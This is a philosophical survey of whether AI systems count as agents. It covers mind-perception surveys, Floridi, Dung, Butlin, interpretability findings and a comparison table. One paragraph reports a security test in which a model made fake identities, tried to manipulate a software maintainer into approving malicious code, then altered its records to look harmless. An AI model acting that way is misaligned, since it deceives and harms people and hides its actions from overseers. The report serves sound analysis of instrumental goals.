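People without philosophical training also seem to separate the two. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed more than 2,000 people online about 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Participants compared the characters in pairs, judging, for example, whether the girl or the chimpanzee was better able to feel pain. The researchers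 asked about 18 mental capacities in all.

They then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two groups. "Experience" covered 11 capacities, such as hunger, fear, pain and consciousness, and explained 88% of the variation in the ratings. "Agency" covered seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, and explained another 8%. Adults scored high on both. The baby scored high on experience and very low on agency, and God had the opposite profile. Raters attributed some agency and almost no experience to Kismet.

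The two groups of capacities also correlated with different moral judgements. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.22 for experience). The more experience they saw, the more reluctant they were to harm it (0.85, compared with 0.26 for agency). This is close to the philosophers' distinction between moral agents and moral patients. However, the correlations are based on only 13 characters, and the number of groups depends partly on which capacities researchers ask about. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) asked about 40 capacities and found three groups, which they called body, heart and mind.

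Ali Ladak and colleagues, in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), asked 975 people to rate 26 entities, including several AI products then in use. On average, participants rated AI systems' agency between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. They considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, but held a Tesla in self-driving mode about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. People evidently blame machines even when they don't see much of a mind in them, perhaps because a car can kill someone, while a chatbot's mistakes usually look less dramatic.

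Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans and found that 67% gave ChatGPT some possibility of having experiences. This doesn't clearly contradict the comparison with a rock, because they counted every answer above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, so the 67% could include people who thought it extremely unlikely that ChatGPT felt anything. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings, perhaps because they notice something others miss, or because a program that talks about its feelings becomes harder to doubt the more people use it.

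## Which artificial systems count as agents

People's impressions of ChatGPT and self-driving cars are weak evidence of what these systems are. Under a functional definition, a program that has learned to play chess is an agent, as is a language model that can use tools, while a simple thermostat is a borderline case. Whether any of them acts intentionally is disputed. Researchers have found states inside language models that function partly as plans and beliefs, but the evidence is patchy. No current system is a moral agent under the more demanding accounts of moral agency.

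### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that AI has already separated acting from thinking. He writes that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT "do not think, reason or understand". They work statistically on the form of a text, whereas people work with its meaning, but the models' results are often just as good. He concludes that we have "liberated agency from intelligence". By "agency" he means making a difference and being able to learn to make a better one. A sea wave can do only the first, whereas ChatGPT improved through reinforcement learning. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), Floridi later proposed the name "Artificial Agency" to distinguish this from biological purpose, mechanical determinism and human intention.

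If Floridi is right, software is a better counterexample than a bacterium to the thesis that agency requires cognition, because software does things that people need thought to do. But he has to show both that the models act successfully and that they have no intelligence. Their successes are easy to see, and his case that they lack intelligence rests partly on their mistakes. When he asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, it failed to answer "Laura". However, people also miss riddles, and he noted that such errors tend not to last. If he treats a wrong answer as showing a lack of understanding, he should accept a right one as some evidence of understanding.

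Floridi's other reason is that the models only process form. That is true at one level of description, but describing a brain as cells exchanging chemicals also leaves out meaning, and we don't infer from this that brains understand nothing. Striano observes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether problem-solving amounts to intelligence probably depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, the models have some, and Floridi hasn't separated intelligence from agency. If it is conscious understanding, his claim is plausible, but neither the models' mistakes nor their use of statistics establishes it.

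Another criticism is that people supply the missing intelligence. ChatGPT writes nothing until somebody prompts it, and it writes little of value unless that person knows what to ask for and what to correct. Van Lier therefore concludes in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that the agent is the user and the model together, and that this joint agent thinks. Her description suited the chatbots of 2023 better than it suits a program that compares fares overnight while its customer sleeps. It also explains little about what the program itself does, just as a sender's knowledge of where a parcel should go doesn't explain how the courier finds the house.

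Van Lier also complains that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. Floridi and Sanders began their 2004 paper with a definition that counts both a man called Jan and an earthquake as agents, since both change their surroundings. Van Lier would reserve the word for things that have some say in what they do. She admits that this is hard to apply to a "self-driving laboratory", in which an AI system generates hypotheses and controls the robot that tests them. One could call the laboratory autonomous or say that it automates a routine at a higher level than before. But her complaint is a little unfair to Floridi and Sanders, who went on to require interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, the last of which an earthquake lacks because it can't change the rules by which it operates.

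Even those three conditions may be too easy to meet. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all three but aren't agents, because their behaviour makes sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. He uses this comparison to argue against the view that existing AI systems are agents in the way that organisms are. The comparison works well for a spelling checker inside a word processor, but less well for a program that runs a whole errand. A courier's route also makes sense only given what other people want delivered, yet a courier is an agent.

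### Agency by degrees

Disputes like these are one reason to ask how much agency a system has, and of what sort, instead of whether it is an agent. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** people can predict or explain the system better by attributing goals to it. A chess program qualifies, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining.
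- **Autonomy:** the system starts its own behaviour and, at higher levels, relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without somebody else having to act for it.
- **Planning:** it makes choices that depend on one another over time, and it has learned that some outcomes are worth having because of what they lead to.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons.

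The first of these borrows Dennett's intentional stance and so requires no particular inner states. But Dung adds a higher level, at which a system represents how valuable an outcome is separately from how to bring it about. Psychologists test for this in animals by making a reward less attractive. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food and then comes to dislike that food should press less often, even before it tries the lever again, whereas a rat acting out of habit would keep pressing. One could test the flight-booking program in the same way, by telling it that the customer no longer likes her usual airline.

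Every other dimension presupposes some goal-directedness. A robot that picked its movements at random might start by itself and knock things over, but it wouldn't be an agent. Beyond that, a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. Dung says that system $A$ has more agency than system $B$, without qualification, only if it scores at least as well on all five and better on at least one:

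$$A \succ B \iff a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } a_i > b_i \text{ for some } i$$

Under this rule, many pairs of systems can't be ranked by agency. For example, a cat starts its own behaviour and acquires preferences that nobody gave it, while a booking program may plan a trip months in advance. Neither counts as having more agency than the other, which seems right.

Efficacy is the least convincing dimension. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has diminished agency in this respect. But if she is working out how to get her son to visit, she has lost mainly the power to carry out her decisions. Dung also rates a program that plays a video game low on efficacy because its environment is virtual, but a program that makes bookings also works in a virtual environment, and it spends real money.

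Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) instead lists seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system that represents its surroundings and has a goal can form expectations about the value of each available action and choose among them. It can then correct those expectations when the result is a surprise, so it also learns by acting.

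"Does Being an Agent Require Cognition?" applies its list to machines and animals alike. It attributes hardly any agency to a motion-sensitive light switch, which starts a fixed response to a stimulus. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level scores low on the list, roughly like a sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. According to the paper, there is little reason to deny that either is an agent, because both use information to get something done. A speck of dust in a draught might follow the same path without doing so. Systems that only classify images or predict the shapes of proteins usually don't count, because they take no further action.

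Chai and Railton think that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts. They contrast those versions with a language-model agent that a user asks to buy a cinema ticket. Without further instructions, the agent looks up showtimes and reviews, considers which films the user has liked before, and buys the ticket.

The two lists differ in how they relate agency to cognition. Chai and Railton's begins with representation, so any system with more than the most basic agency has cognition more or less by definition. On Dung's list, behaviour alone can satisfy goal-directedness. He insists that agency is not the same as cognition and that no account of cognition he knows of has degrees matching his dimensions. Neither list can prove that agency requires cognition, because a list of capacities reflects what its makers think agency is for. The lists are more useful for describing what a particular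 system lacks.

### Butlin on learning from consequences

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) looks for agency in how a system came to behave as it does. He argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that programs trained by supervised learning are not. Supervised learning compares a program's output with a correct answer, such as the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In reinforcement learning, the program gets only a reward, often long after the action that earned it. Both kinds of program learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning makes a program sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it makes possible later.

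In chess, for instance, a program might be able to take a pawn or to give up a knight for a winning attack. Using invented rewards, the pawn is worth 1 and leads to nothing else. Losing the knight costs 3 but leads to a win worth 10. Reinforcement learning favours the larger total:

$$G_{\text{pawn}} = 1 + 0 = 1, \qquad G_{\text{knight}} = -3 + 10 = 7$$

A supervised program might also give up the knight, but it would do so because a grandmaster did in a game it was trained to copy, not because such moves had led to wins. AlphaZero, which learned chess and go by playing against itself, is a clear case of a program that makes moves because similar ones have led to wins. Chai and Railton report its developers' claim that it played better as they removed human input.

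Butlin's criterion gives a good reason to treat a game-playing learner differently from a thermostat, whose behaviour comes from its designer's learning. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, the criterion excludes behaviour that comes wholly from a designer's knowledge or from a lucky change. This has the odd consequence that if somebody typed in an exact copy of AlphaZero by luck, the copy would play just as well as the original but would not be an agent, at least until it learned something. Anyone who defines agency by what a system does now will reject that conclusion. Butlin can reply that he wants to explain the behaviour, and that luck and learning are different explanations.

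The slides also describe his worry that language agents don't seem to pursue goals, because they choose their words by sampling from a statistical model of human language. A model that has only learned to predict the next word is much like the program that copies grandmasters. It might write "book the early flight" because people write such things. But developers usually train the model further. If they reward it for completing tasks that take many steps, it can learn to check the customer's passport before paying because trips go wrong otherwise. By Butlin's criterion, whether a language-model agent is an agent depends on its training, so of two programs that look alike to a customer, one could be an agent and the other not.

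Butlin goes further and argues that a reinforcement learner acts for reasons if it represents what its actions lead to and chooses accordingly. Dung disagrees, because the brain's motor system also calculates with representations that a person can neither reflect on nor experience, and those calculations aren't her reasons for reaching for a cup. He thinks that a system must own its reasons, and that having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons would be enough. He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way. This would have to be possible if O'Brien's cat had a reason to give up the pigeon.

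### Goals that somebody else assigned

Critics of artificial agency often point out that a program's goals come from outside. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI system has no goals of its own, and reports the view that such systems won't have agency until they can deliberate about goals they have set for themselves. Chai and Railton accept that passengers choose where a driverless car goes, and that the car is free only to form sub-goals and plans.

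What this proves depends on what makes a goal one's own. If the goal must not have come from anyone or anything else, Sebo's comparison with human biology and upbringing suggests that people have few goals of their own either. If it only has to guide what the system does, the booking program has a goal of its own when it searches for a flight that lands by noon. Critics usually hold a view in between, on which a goal is an agent's own if the agent can examine it and decide whether to keep it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* describes a hierarchical view of this kind. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask why she eats under stress and resolve to stop.

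That difference is real, and most AI systems are like the dog in this respect. But the dog still acts when it eats. The objection is therefore a reason to deny that a program governs itself, but it doesn't show that the program doesn't act.

Not all of a system's goals come from outside. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model researched software maintainers, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system adopts because they help it achieve a programmed goal. Nobody had told the model to deceive a maintainer, but it did so to complete a task it had been given,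 so the episode doesn't show that a model can choose what to pursue for its own sake.

The embodied objection, that nothing is at stake for the model, concerns what goals mean to a system more than where they came from.

### Evidence from inside language models

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says that AI systems aren't known to have mental states such as beliefs and desires, and suggests that they therefore lack a fundamental feature of genuine agency. But not having found such states is weak evidence that they're absent unless researchers have looked in the right places, and researchers have only recently had tools for looking inside language models.

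Anthropic's researchers used such tools in 2025 to examine how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", they found activity corresponding to the word "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". Because the model produces text one piece at a time, it could instead have written most of the line before choosing a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the line ended in "habit", and when they put in activity for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

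This is good evidence that the model planned, in a modest sense. The state came before the behaviour and represented something the model had not yet written, and altering the state changed the behaviour. A table of stored responses would have no such state to alter. But the plan covered only one line of verse, so it doesn't show whether the model has anything like an intention that lasts through a week's work. The researchers also said that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

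Beliefs have been harder to identify. In 2023, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined two methods meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a sentence as true. The methods did well on sentences like those they had been trained on but often failed when "not" was inserted, which suggests that they were probably tracking something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann did not conclude that the models had no beliefs. The methods may have been measuring the wrong thing, and a model might predict text better if it kept track of what is true.

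Changes of prompt raise a similar difficulty. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of a prompt, such as its spacing and punctuation. For one fairly small model, Llama 2 13B, accuracy on a task could differ by as much as 76 percentage points. People give different answers when somebody rewords a question, but rarely when only its format changes. If a program appears to believe that the early flight is full when the data are in one format and that it has seats when they are in another, it's doubtful that it has a belief about the flight. But Sclar and colleagues measured accuracy, so the model may have had the information and failed to use it. Their result is also weak evidence about how stable much larger and later models are.

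Dung borrows conditions for belief that help in judging such findings. A believer's informational states must combine with one another and with different motives, have some structure, and change in the light of new evidence. A booking program seems to meet some of these conditions. If it receives a report that an airport has closed, it can use the information to find one customer a different route and to advise a second customer to stay at home. Prompt sensitivity counts against the program having beliefs, because a state that appears or disappears when a prompt's punctuation changes can't combine with many other states or motives.

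Some philosophers think we can tell whether a system is an agent without examining its internal workings. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from observable behavior, such as ChatGPT answering questions, and argue that answering a question implies knowing something, and that knowing something implies believing it. They reject the objection that the model is "just" a predictor of words, since people might equally be "just" collections of cells, and they are right to reject it. But Floridi would deny that the model answers questions in a sense that implies knowledge. A railway timetable answers the question of when the train leaves, and it has no beliefs. The timetable can't handle follow-up questions, though, so the comparison supports Floridi less as models get better at handling them.

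On a middle view, an agent must have inner states, but they need not be human ones. Fourie quotes Christian List's definition of an intentional agent as an entity with states that encode how things are, other states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to interact with its environment on that basis. List thinks electronic hardware could support such an agent. The world-model theorem gives some reason to expect states that encode how things are in very capable systems, and researchers found something a little like the other kind in the rhyming experiment. Neither result shows that a current language-model agent has a stable set of both.

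### Four systems compared

The table shows whether each of four kinds of agency applies to a simple thermostat, a program such as AlphaZero, a chatbot that can only write replies, and a language-model agent such as the flight-booking program. "Disputed" means that at least two of the accounts give different answers.

| | Minimal agency | Functional agency | Intentional agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
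| Simple thermostat | Disputed: it responds to a stimulus, which is the lowest degree of agency for Chai and Railton, but missing its setting does it no harm (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Disputed: it has built-in preferences (Poole and Mackworth), but it wouldn't adapt if a cooler replaced the heater (Kenton and colleagues) | No: it has no beliefs that could combine with different motives (Dung) | No: it has no moral concepts (Semler) |
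| Game-playing learner | Disputed: it seeks to win (Dung), but it doesn't maintain itself (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Yes: it has learned which moves pay off later (Butlin) | Disputed: it acts for reasons if it looks ahead with a model (Butlin), but it can't reflect on them (Dung) | No: it has no moral concepts (Semler) |
| Chatbot without tools | Disputed: one can predict it by giving it the goal of predicting text (Dung), but it doesn't maintain itself (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Disputed: it does tasks successfully and improves with training (Floridi), but it only reacts to prompts (Chai and Railton) | Disputed: it answers questions and so has beliefs (Cappelen and Dever), or it understands nothing (Floridi) | No: it does nothing without a prompt (Floridi and Sanders) and has no moral understanding (Semler) |
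| Language-model agent | Disputed, for the same reasons as the chatbot | Yes: it gathers information, makes plans and carries them out (Chai and Railton) | Disputed: it qualifies if it has stable states for facts and goals (List), which nobody has established | Disputed: its actions can do good or evil (Floridi and Sanders), but it is unlikely to meet a higher standard (Fourie) |

Nearly all disputes about minimal agency are about whether an agent must keep itself in existence. Someone who thinks it must will not count any system in the table as an agent, however clever the systems become, unless engineers build one that has to repair or sustain itself. If goal-directed behaviour is enough, they all count except perhaps the thermostat.

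The thermostat's functional agency is disputed because accounts disagree about how much a system has to adjust to count as an agent. The chatbot can adjust a great deal within a conversation, but it can't act on the flight it recommends. Once developers let it search for flights and pay for them, it counts as a functional agent, although the model may be exactly the same. Its intentional agency shouldn't change, because permission to search and pay doesn't give the model beliefs about flights that it lacked before.

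Most of the disagreement about moral agency concerns the word "moral". A booking program that adapts to its customer and can cheat her may count as a moral agent on Floridi and Sanders's account. Fourie thinks the usual threshold is so high that probably no AI technology meets it. He recommends asking separately whether a system could be a legal agent, meaning a legal person whose actions can create or change rights and duties. Chai and Railton similarly suggest that the law might regulate AI agents much as it regulates companies, which it holds accountable without assuming that they have a unified mind.
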